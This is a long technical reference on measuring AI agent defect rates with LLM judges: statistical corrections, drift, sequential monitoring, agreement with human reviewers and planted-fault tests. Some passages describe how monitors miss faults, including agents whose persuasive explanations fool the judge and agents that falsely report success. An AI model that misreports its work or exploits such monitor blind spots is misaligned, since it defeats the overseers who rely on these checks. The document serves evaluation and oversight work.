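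If the team ignores the judge and estimates the defect rate from 200 random live traces labelled by reviewers, the margin of error is about 3.1 points, half that of the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is better than human labels alone. If its recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% in the most favourable case, where half the runs are defective, and about 95% when 5.5% are defective. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

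### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the judge's average over all runs, then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled ones:

P = F − (F_L − P_L).

F_L is the judge's flag rate on the labelled traces, and P_L is the share of those traces that reviewers found defective. Suppose reviewers find defects in 11 of 200 random traces (P_L = 5.5%) and the judge flags 17 of the 200 (F_L = 8.5%). The judge's rate is 3 points too high on these traces, so the team subtracts 3 points from the judge's 8% flag rate on all traffic and estimates a defect rate of 5%.

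The method never divides by J, so a poor judge does not make the estimate explode. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review, counts it as the method's main strength that the result stays valid even if the predictor is wrong, because the method never treats predictions as the truth. A poor judge can still add noise, though. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight λ:

P = P_L + λ(F − F_L).

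With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The method uses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. For the airline's judge, that λ is about 0.38, and the estimate becomes 5.3%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all of these estimates. The table applies them to 10,000 judged runs and 200 randomly chosen human labels at a prevalence of 5.5%. Its margins are for 95% intervals, in percentage points.

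| Method | Recall 0.60, specificity 0.95 | Recall 0.90, specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.1 | ±2.5 |
| PPI | ±3.7 | ±2.2 |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 | ±1.9 |

A team without a judge could reach ±2.8 by labelling about 250 traces instead of 200. At least for estimating prevalence, the weaker judge's 10,000 verdicts are therefore worth about 50 human labels, and the better judge's about 320.

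Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering of the three corrections holds in large samples whenever the labelled traces are drawn at random from the same traffic. The ordering also held in their simulations, where Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when recall and specificity were both 0.6. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, and used a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is almost the whole possible range. For several combinations of judge and model pair, the interval around the uncorrected score never contained the true rate.

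Even in the PPI++ result, it is plausible that the judges added almost nothing to the human labels. A tenth of those votes is 41 to 49 labels, and a textbook interval from the labels alone would be at most about 0.26 wide. The judges' J on this data was between 0.14 and 0.46.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for a different reason. Calibration sets are often assembled separately and contain a higher share of defects than live traffic, which biases PPI's estimate. If half the calibration traces were defective, the airline's judge would flag 32.5% of the set, which is 17.5 points too few. PPI would add those 17.5 points to the live flag rate and report 25.5% instead of 5.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5.5%, because it takes only recall and specificity from the calibration set, and neither depends on the share of defective traces in it. Lee and colleagues confirm this in a simulation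 where only the prevalence differs between the two sets.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. PPI++ is the better choice if the team can label a random sample of the traffic it wants to measure. Rogan-Gladen suits a calibration set collected in some other way, provided the judge has the same error rates on that set as on the traffic. That condition is hard to meet when the agent changes every few weeks.

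### How drift hides

Suppose the airline updates its agent. The new version writes more persuasive explanations, so the judge's recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Prevalence rises from 5.5% to 10%, and specificity stays at 0.95.

| Per 10,000 runs | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Defects the judge flags | 327 | 400 |
| Defects the judge misses | 218 | 600 |
| False alarms | 473 | 450 |
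| Flag rate | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen estimate with the old calibration | 5.5% | 6.4% |

The number of missed defects has almost tripled, but the flag rate has changed by only half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, the team would need to judge about 48,000 runs before the update and as many after it. The share of flagged runs that really have a defect has risen from 41% to 47%, so a reviewer who sees only flagged runs might conclude that the judge has improved.

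This is because the flag rate depends on three unknowns. A prevalence of 12% and a recall of 0.30 would also have left the flag rate at exactly 8.0%. Only new human labels can distinguish these cases. In this example, reviewing about 540 randomly chosen traces from each version would give the same 80% chance of detecting the rise in defects directly.

Old calibration can even make a comparison worse. If the judge's error rates change and shift the flag rate, the Rogan-Gladen formula divides that shift by J and so enlarges it. If prevalence had stayed at 10% and only recall had fallen, the flag rate would have dropped from 10.5% to 8.5%, and the corrected estimate from 10% to 6.4%. The team would have concluded that the update reduced defects, when it had only made them harder for the judge to detect.

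A judge's error rates can change between versions of a real agent even when the judge stays the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) studied 35 public versions of a coding agent, whose patches were scored by whether they passed a project's tests. Three judges with fixed models and prompts compared 20 pairs of successive versions on 250 tasks. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, a detectable part of the error came from the judge treating the two versions differently. Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more of the failed patches when these came from more capable agents, so their recall, the share of failed patches they caught, fell as the agents improved. Li found the same association in a second family of coding agents, though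 on the same tasks. These results depend on the tests, which are sometimes wrong, and a human review of the patches has yet to be done.

Fiedler reports a case in which sharing calibration between two models reversed their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 22 points behind with one judge and 33 points behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. This check is useful but can miss a problem. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear difference between two models that were practically tied. PPI++ with separate labels for each model showed no clear difference in maths.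 In biology it got the direction right but overstated the gap.

A change in the judge is easier to detect. The judge usually runs on a commercial model that the provider can update without notice, and the team may also edit its prompt. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so if the scores move, the judge has changed. In tests on chatbot responses, this method correctly identified a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When a stricter judge prompt also lowered the live scores, the method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other 10.

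However, anchors don't measure how well the judge scores new kinds of output, a limitation Jiapeng Li notes for anchors in general. If the updated agent's persuasive explanations fool the judge, the judge's scores on the old anchors won't change.

A change in traffic can also change the judge's error rates, even if the agent and the judge stay the same. Suppose the judge catches 90% of defects in new bookings and 40% in cancellations, and the defects are split evenly between the two. Its overall recall is 65%. If a storm raises cancellations' share of the defects to 80%, recall drops to 50%. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this kind of loss judge drift. It also warns that a prompt revision which fixes known failures can break cases the judge used to get right, so the team has to check the revised judge on both the known failures and the cases it previously got right.

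A team therefore needs fresh labels after a new agent version, a new judge model or prompt, or a marked change in what customers ask for. It should also label a small random sample regularly, because it won't hear about every change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that people recheck every week on about 300 items. Several raters label each item, and the team retunes the judge if it agrees with their majority much less than a typical rater does. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only where the calibration traces resemble the traffic, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values. This is good advice, although nobody has yet tried the full protocol on real agents with live judges.

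### Checking the dashboard every day

The more often a team checks for drift, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a conventional test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the team runs it on each day's new traces, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Yitao Li ran a standard test on a rolling window of judge scores, repeating it after every new observation. The test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In the runs where the judge did change, 16 of the 60 "detections" came before the change.

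A sequential test allows the team to check the flag rate as often as it likes. In one kind, the team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets repeatedly against the claim that the flag rate is still 8% or lower. It might multiply the stake by 1.46 for every flagged run and by 0.96 for every unflagged one. If the flag rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.46 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 1, so the bets make no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the team keeps watching, so the team raises the alarm at 20. If the flag rate rises to 12%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 320 runs.

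The team may change the size of its bets as it learns, provided it fixes each bet before seeing the next run. If it watches several figures at once, it has to raise the threshold. Five rubric questions across two groups of traffic make ten stakes, and each must reach 200 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. However, a sequential test usually needs more data than a single test at a date fixed in advance.

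A sequential test on the flag rate still can't detect the drift in the table above, because the flag rate hardly moved. The team can run the same kind of test on the human-reviewed random sample, betting on defects instead of flags. This test will take longer to detect a change because the sample has fewer traces, but it tests the defect rate directly.

### Rare defects

If one run in 1,000 is defective, a random sample of 1,000 traces has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no defects. The team would need about 3,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A sample of 1,000 with no defects rules out only defect rates above roughly 0.3%, so an agent with 10,000 conversations a day could still be producing about 30 defects a day.

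The judge is little help in estimating such a rate. With a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, it would flag 5.06% of runs, compared with 5.00% if there were no defects. To tell these apart with the Rogan-Gladen formula, the team would need around 600,000 labelled defect-free traces to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough. Only one in 84 flagged runs would have a defect.

Stratified sampling works much better if the team knows where a defect can occur. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 the airline's agent accepts a reason for cancelling that the customer's insurance doesn't cover. This can only happen in the 3% of runs that involve a cancellation, where it happens once in 30 runs. A random sample of 100 cancellations has a 97% chance of containing at least one case. If reviewers find three cases in the sample, the team multiplies that 3% defect rate by the 3% of runs that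 involve a cancellation and estimates an overall rate of 0.09%.

The same reweighting works whenever the team knows each trace's chance of selection and no trace's chance is zero. A trace with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten traces, and one with a 1 in 190 chance counts as 190. Weighting also makes PPI usable when the team has deliberately labelled a larger share of the suspicious traces.

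Many teams would rather stratify by the judge's verdict, as the weekly check on recommendation explanations does. This gives a good estimate of precision but an unreliable one of recall. If 100,000 runs contain 100 defects and the judge flags 60 of them, the other 40 are scattered among about 95,000 unflagged runs. If reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged runs, there is an 81% chance that they find none of the 40, and the team will conclude that the judge misses nothing. If they find one, it counts as 190 defects, and the estimated total is more than twice the true number.

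Strata also help with monitoring. Yitao Li simulated a drop in quality that was confined to one topic and that the cheap judge scoring every item could not detect. A stronger judge evaluated 10–30% of the items. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but one that kept a separate stake for each topic detected it with the same number of calls to the stronger judge.

### Asking the same judge again

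Since a judge's verdicts vary between calls, some teams ask it several times and take the majority. This reduces random error but not the errors a judge makes consistently. Suppose each call has an independent 60% chance of flagging any given defect and a 5% chance of flagging any given sound run. A majority of five calls would raise recall from 60% to 68% and cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

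But a recall of 0.60 can also mean that the judge always catches 60% of the defects and never catches the other 40%. In that case five votes give the same recall as one. This is likely because every call sees the same trace. If the trace of the forbidden cancellation omits the booking date, every call lacks that fact. Voting can even lower recall. If the judge notices a defect in 30% of calls, a majority of five calls will notice it only 16% of the time.

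Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test answer and averaged the verdicts. On the maths questions, the averages still overstated one model's accuracy by about 4 points and the other's by about 9. Fiedler computed the PPI++ correction from these averages because five verdicts on the same answer do not count as five separate answers.

Different models also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

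In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a lower correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Repeated calls to a single judge probably share even more errors, though neither paper tested that.

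A team can cheaply test whether voting is worth the cost by running the judge five times on each trace in its calibration set. If the verdicts rarely change between runs, the extra calls add little. If they change often, the majority verdict's recall and specificity can differ from those of a single run, and a team that uses voting should base any correction on the majority verdict's rates.

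## Judges compared with human reviewers

Researchers measure a judge's error rates by having people label the same runs. In published comparisons, agreement ranges from moderate to nearly perfect, and much of the difference seems to depend on what the judge has to decide and what evidence it receives.

### From chat answers to agent traces

Using a language model as a judge became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Two chatbots answer the same question, and the judge picks the better answer or calls a tie. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of human experts.

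Excluding ties, GPT-4 and an expert picked the same winner 85% of the time, slightly more often than two experts did (81%). When ties count, agreement drops to 66% for GPT-4 and an expert, and to 63% for two experts. Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and about 33% with them.

The paper also identified several biases. Judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, often the first (position bias), or because it was longer (verbosity bias). Some seemed to favour their own answers (self-enhancement bias), but the data were too limited to confirm this. Judges also made mistakes when grading maths. Researchers now test agent judges for such weaknesses by deliberately altering traces.

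A judge's agreement with humans on chat answers is weak evidence of how well it finds defects in traces. In a chat comparison either answer can win, so the two outcomes are about equally common, whereas a defect may occur in one run in a hundred. The two answers also contain everything the judge needs, but in the forbidden cancellation the closing message reads well and the fault is in a booking date several steps earlier. Finally, MT-Bench measures preferences, so a person who prefers the more fluent answer isn't making a mistake, but a reviewer who passes the cancellation because the agent was fluent has missed a defect.

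### Judges of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on agents that work in a web browser. Agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks, such as posting on a forum, buying a product or updating a schedule in business software. The tasks came from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the 1,302 traces, recording whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating actions. The study then measured how well twelve judges reproduced these labels.

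No judge did best on all five benchmarks, and none reached 70% precision in identifying successful runs, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The judges were better at catching failures than this figure suggests, because most runs in the test were failures. The published success rates and precision figures show how well GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision, caught failed runs. The table compares it with the benchmarks' own code checks on the three largest sets of tasks.

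| | Failed runs | Judge: recall | Judge: false-positive rate | Code: recall | Code: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (everyday websites) | 191 of 310 | 76% | 11% | 91% | 46% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 197 of 276 | 80% | 14% | 96% | 42% |
| WorkArena++ (office software) | 296 of 348 | 94% | 44% | 99% | 62% |

If only 10% of runs were defective and a judge had the WebArena error rates, about 97% of the runs it passed would be sound. But its error rates change with the tasks. On WorkArena++, the same judge rejected 44% of successful runs, so a team can't rely on error rates from a benchmark that only loosely resembles its product.

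The code checks caught nearly all failures but also rejected roughly half of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the check accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the right answer in a full sentence failed. The problem comes from matching free text, so a script that compares a booking date with a cancellation date doesn't have it.

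Lù and colleagues also read traces that the judge got wrong. In one, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. These two examples don't show how often judges make such mistakes, but they suggest that what Advani calls false success can mislead the judge as well as the customer.

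### Why precision collapses on side effects

Lù and colleagues ran a cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini, with four combinations of inputs. Its precision was 61–65% on success but only about 7% on side effects, so about 13 of every 14 runs it flagged as having side effects were false alarms.

Precision falls as a property becomes rarer, so rarity alone could explain the gap. If a judge flags 76% of the runs that have a property and 20% of the runs that don't, its precision is 62% when 30% of runs have the property and 7% when only 2% do.

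However, the judge may also have been worse at recognising side effects. At its highest recall, 76%, it flagged more than ten runs for every run that had a side effect, so side effects occurred in at most about 9% of runs. If they occurred in 5% of runs, the judge flagged more than half of all runs, and their rarity explains only part of its low precision.

The judge's results also depended on what it was shown. It always saw the agent's reasoning and actions, and it could also receive a screenshot of the final page, a text outline of the page, or both. With neither, it caught 76% of side effects and 59% of loops. With the screenshot alone, those figures fell to 32% and 19%, although its precision on success rose from 61% to 65%. Lù and colleagues suspect that extra information distracts the judge. An input that helps with one rubric question can therefore hurt another, so a team with several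 questions has reason to check its effect on each.

### Right order, wrong success rate

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer judges on agents that operate Android phones. Four models attempted 289 tasks from six benchmarks. Nine graduate students labelled the 931 traces as successes or failures, with two to four students on each trace. The 30 judges each paired one of six methods with one of five models.

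Accuracy, the share of traces on which the judge matched the final human label, ranged from 76% to 91%. The two most accurate judges used the simplest method, which gives the model the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run. It reached 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini. More elaborate methods did no better on the whole, and the two weakest were purpose-built. Accuracy also depended on the model. One method scored 80% with Qwen2.5-VL and 91% with GPT-5-mini.

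Wang and colleagues then checked whether each judge could rank agents and estimate their success rates. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the judge put the agents in the same order as people did. Recall and false-positive rate refer to failed runs, as elsewhere in this reference.

| Method and model | Recall | False-positive rate | Rank correlation | Mean error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
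| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 4% | 0.97 | 6 points |
| AgentRewardBench method, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 8% | 0.97 | 4 points |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL | 60% | 2% | 0.92 | 17 points |
| A3 subgoal method, GPT-5-mini | 94% | 36% | 0.90 | 16 points |
| AndroidArena method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 33% | 0.69 | 15 points |

A judge can thus rank agents well and still misstate their success rates. The SPA-Bench method with Qwen missed 40% of failed runs, and the A3 method with GPT-5-mini rejected 36% of successful ones, yet both put the agents in nearly the right order. By the flag-rate formula, a judge with Qwen's error rates flags 31% of runs for an agent that fails in 50%, and 13% for an agent that fails in 20%. These flag rates rank the two agents correctly but greatly understate how often each one fails.

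A judge that makes mistakes can rank agents reliably only if it makes the same kinds of mistakes, at the same rates, with every agent. The AndroidArena method with Claude ranked the agents much less accurately than the A3 method did, although the two had similar overall error rates. This is probably because the AndroidArena method's error rates varied more between agents.

The ranking test was also fairly easy. The 24 "agents" are four models on six benchmarks, so the order partly reflects which benchmarks have easier tasks, and the true success rates range from 14% to 89%. A team comparing two versions of one agent might be looking for a difference of two points. The gaps were smaller on the web tasks. On WebArena, GPT-4o as a judge placed the Qwen agent slightly ahead of the GPT-4o agent (53% to 50%), while the experts placed the Qwen agent behind (33% to 42%). With 78 runs per agent, chance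 could explain either gap.

The choice of model can even reverse the direction of a judge's errors. Wang and colleagues collected the traces on which at least four of the five borrowed methods were wrong. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 traces were failed runs that the judges had passed, while with GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 were successful runs that the judges had rejected. Qwen's most common mistakes were accepting a partly finished task and overlooking a condition in the request, such as the "nearest" car park. An overlooked condition also makes the cancellation of 15 May a defect, so a team that is mainly worried about forbidden actions should look at a model's recall before its accuracy.

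### Judging single steps

A judge's score for a whole run doesn't show developers which step to fix. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had people label every step that agents took while using Linux desktops. The 305 tasks break down into 2,814 subgoals, such as opening a file or adding a slide, which the agent must complete in order. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

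The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort. It labelled all the steps in a trace in one call, which included a screenshot of each step and cost about $0.82. The table gives its macro-F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

| Question about the step | Judge | Human | Kappa between two people |
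|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0.99 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 | 0.94 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 | 0.87 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 | 0.85 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent was doing and whether it had finished, but much worse at recognising when a subgoal was infeasible. People considered the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps and the judge in only 5.1%, so the judge found at most a third of those steps. More reasoning made this worse, since the same model without reasoning labelled 9.7% of steps infeasible. The progress score also slightly overstates the judge's accuracy, because it covers only steps on which the judge got feasibility right.

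Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. A menu option may look unavailable until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds a function to a program but also breaks the program may or may not count as progress. People also disagreed more on these questions, but their kappas of 0.85 and 0.87 are still high, so ambiguity can explain only part of the judge's shortfall. A team could use this judge to count the subgoals an agent completed, but would have less reason to trust its assessment of when the agent should have given up.

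### A case of high agreement

The judge in *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) agreed with people much more closely. The benchmark tests whether phone agents act on a particular user's wishes when the request leaves out details. If the user asks for "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the user's history but has to ask for the time and the number of guests. Each of the 130 tasks has about five pass-or-fail criteria, which Claude Sonnet 5 judges.

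On 100 sampled traces, the judge agreed with human labels on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. In 97 of the 100 traces, it agreed with them on whether the whole task succeeded, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement on whole tasks is higher because a task fails if any criterion fails, so a disagreement about one criterion often doesn't change the overall verdict. Agreement on criteria is more relevant for a team that wants to know which rule an agent broke.

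The table compares this study with the other two that judged whole runs. The kappas for the web and phone agents are calculated from the published counts and error rates.

| | What the judge decides | Reference answer | Failures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues: GPT-4o on WebArena | Whether the agent achieved the goal | No | 62% | 0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues: best of 30 judges on phone agents | Whether the agent achieved the goal | No | 47% | 0.82 |
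| Ning and colleagues: each criterion | One narrow condition | Yes | About a quarter | 0.89 |
| Ning and colleagues: whole task | Whether all the conditions hold | Yes | About half | 0.94 |

The reference answers probably matter most. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a friend back for last night's show. The reference answer gives the friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the amount, $85, so the judge only has to check whether the agent sent that amount to that person. The judge also receives a profile of the user, the time on the phone's clock, and the whole run with screenshots. Live traffic has no reference answers, but an airline can supply part of one, because code can fetch the booking record and the policy and give them to the judge. The customer's true reason for cancelling will still be unknown.

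Narrow criteria make the judge's task easier, but they aren't enough on their own. The A3 subgoal method in the phone study also splits each task into smaller conditions, which a model writes from the request alone, and its accuracy was only 78–84%. In Ning and colleagues' study, eight people revised the tasks and their criteria, and two more ran the tasks to check that the criteria were right. This process left 130 of 188 candidate tasks and presumably removed many of the ambiguous cases that make judges and people disagree. *OSWorld-Pro* is further evidence that even a question as narrow as whether a subgoal is feasible can be hard to judge.

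The mix of classes also raises the agreement score. If the disagreements on *iPrefBench* criteria were evenly split between missed failures and false alarms, the judge's recall would be about 92% and its false-positive rate about 3%. On traffic where 1% of runs violate a criterion, those error rates would give a kappa of about 0.37, and three quarters of the judge's flags would be false alarms. The judge would still be good, but a dashboard showing "0.89 agreement with humans" would mislead anyone who had to review its flags.

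Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than GPT-4o, and comparing these studies can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the reference answers, the criteria or the mix of classes. The simplest way for a team to find out what matters for its own agent is to run the same judge on the same labelled traces with and without the booking record.

### How far reviewers agree with each other

All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Two experts agreed about success on 89.3% of the *AgentRewardBench* traces they both labelled. In the phone study, two students agreed on 88.4% on average. Given the shares of success and failure, both figures correspond to a kappa of a little under 0.8.

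The best phone judge's accuracy of 90.9% is measured against a final label, which the students settled by discussion when they disagreed. The 88.4% is how often two individual students agreed with each other, so the judge's higher figure doesn't show that it is better than a person. If each student is right equally often and they make their mistakes independently, 88.4% agreement means that each is right about 94% of the time. By that estimate, the best judge is somewhat less accurate than a single student.

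Agreement can be higher when people get more training and time. In *OSWorld-Pro*, reviewers labelled each trace without seeing the first labeller's answers, and a trace went back for rework if they disagreed on more than 5% of its steps. This took 5 to 20 hours per task, and few teams could spend that long on live traffic. The people who reviewed a business agent without a judge's help had 65% recall, which suggests that ordinary review can be much less reliable.

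Reviewers' false alarms do the most damage when defects are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces are defective. A careful reviewer finds 9 of them and wrongly marks 3% of the sound traces, which is about 30. The reviewer has now labelled about 39 traces as defective, and a perfect judge would flag only 9 of those. The team would measure the judge's recall as 23% and might replace it with a judge that shares the reviewer's mistakes.

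People also change their minds about what counts as a defect. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners as they graded model outputs and wrote criteria for an automatic grader. As they graded, the practitioners added criteria for kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected and reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Nine people are too few to tell how common it is.

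In the airline example, a reviewer might start by accepting "fine, do it" as an explicit yes to a cancellation. After thirty traces she sees a customer say this before the agent has mentioned the refund, and decides that a yes counts only after the agent has listed the details. Her first thirty labels follow a different rule from the rest. If the team measures a judge against all her labels, some of the judge's apparent errors are due to the change in her standard.

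### What this means for a calibration set

A team should plan on rewriting its rubric. Two reviewers can grade a first batch of perhaps 30 traces together, discuss every case they find difficult, and change the rubric's wording as they go. They then stop changing the rubric and either regrade that batch or leave it out of the calibration set.

Reviewers should label the traces in the set one rubric question at a time, without seeing each other's answers or the judge's. If they disagree on 12% of 200 traces, they have 24 to settle. The team should keep the original answers as well as the final ones, because the originals show which questions people can't agree on. When two reviewers often disagree about whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, a judge can't agree with either of them much more often than they agree with each other, so the team should rewrite the question before trying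 another model.

Human reviewers need enough evidence to judge correctly, and for the forbidden cancellation that includes the booking record. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. The judge, however, should get exactly what it will get in production. If the team calibrates it with a reference answer that it won't have on live traffic, the measured error rates will be too low.

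Because most runs are sound, a second person should recheck every trace that the first reviewers marked defective, along with a random sample of the others. Many teams recheck only the traces on which the judge and the reviewers disagree. This takes less work, but it can only change labels to match the judge's, and it misses any mistake that the judge and the reviewers share.

The team also needs to use separate traces for improving the judge's prompt and for measuring the judge. Otherwise it may add an instruction for each mistake it sees until the judge matches the reviewers on those 200 traces but does no better than before on the next 200. The team should also record which version of the rubric each label followed. If the airline later decides that a yes counts only after the agent has mentioned the refund, the reviewers have to relabel that question, and the judge's old recall and specificity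 on it no longer apply.

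## Planted faults and altered inputs: what a judge's verdict depends on

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. A team can get exact labels by inserting one fault into a run it knows to be sound. The judge then evaluates the two versions separately. If it flags the altered run and passes the original, it has reacted to the fault.

Suppose the customer in the forbidden cancellation really had booked that morning. The booking date in the result of get_reservation_details would change from 12 May to 15 May and the cancellation would be allowed, but the conversation, the tool calls and the closing message could be exactly the same. A judge that flags the original run and passes the altered one has used the date, whereas one that flags both caught the forbidden cancellation only because it would flag any cancellation like it.

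### A support desk with known faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges this way on a simulated support desk for an online shop. The desk's seven tools look up customers, orders and policies, check eligibility, issue refunds, escalate cases and reply. A written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, but the refund tool does not enforce this rule, just as cancel_reservation did not check the booking date.

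A fixed script plays the agent and handles every request correctly. To insert a fault, a program changes one step of the script's run and replays the run so that the tool results stay consistent with the change. This produced 400 traces, of which 100 are clean and 300 contain one of six faults, with 50 traces per fault. The program records which fault it inserted and where, so nobody had to label the traces.

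The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model. It saw only the request and the agent's final reply in one configuration, and every step in the other, with an instruction to check each step against the procedure. The baseline was a set of eight code rules.

| Planted fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Code rules: recall |
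|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds a different amount from the authorised one | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | 0% |

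The first four faults leave the final reply unchanged. The reply-only judge therefore received exactly the same input for the faulty run as for the clean one, yet its recall on these faults was between 34% and 76%. The judge could not see whether a refund had been made without an eligibility check, so its recall is not evidence that it detects such refunds.

### Comparing each fault with its own original

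Paired discrimination exposes this. It is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. If b is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, c the number in which it flags only the original, and n the number of pairs, then

Δ = (b − c) / n.

For the four faults that don't change the reply, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 pairs it judged, so b, c and Δ were all 0. A judge that samples its answers at random might give different verdicts on some pairs, but the differences would go in both directions equally often, so Δ would still be zero on average.

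Recall varied because the judge flagged some kinds of request more often than others. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in three of the four scenarios where the agent correctly escalated the case. A skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount can occur only where a refund is due, so those faults appeared in requests that the judge often flagged even in clean runs.

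Subtracting the overall false-positive rate does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 54.5% of these 200 faults and 33% of all clean runs, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.22. A team would conclude that the judge can detect some of the faults, when it only reacts to refund requests. It might even seem useful on live traffic if most defects involved refunds, but it would keep flagging refunds at the same rate after the team fixed the agent.

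Mohammadi also separates faults that leave the final refund or escalation correct from those that don't. The reply-only judge had 84% recall when the outcome was wrong and 45% when the outcome was correct, so it seems much better at noticing serious failures. The paired figures are +0.39 and +0.05 respectively, and come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

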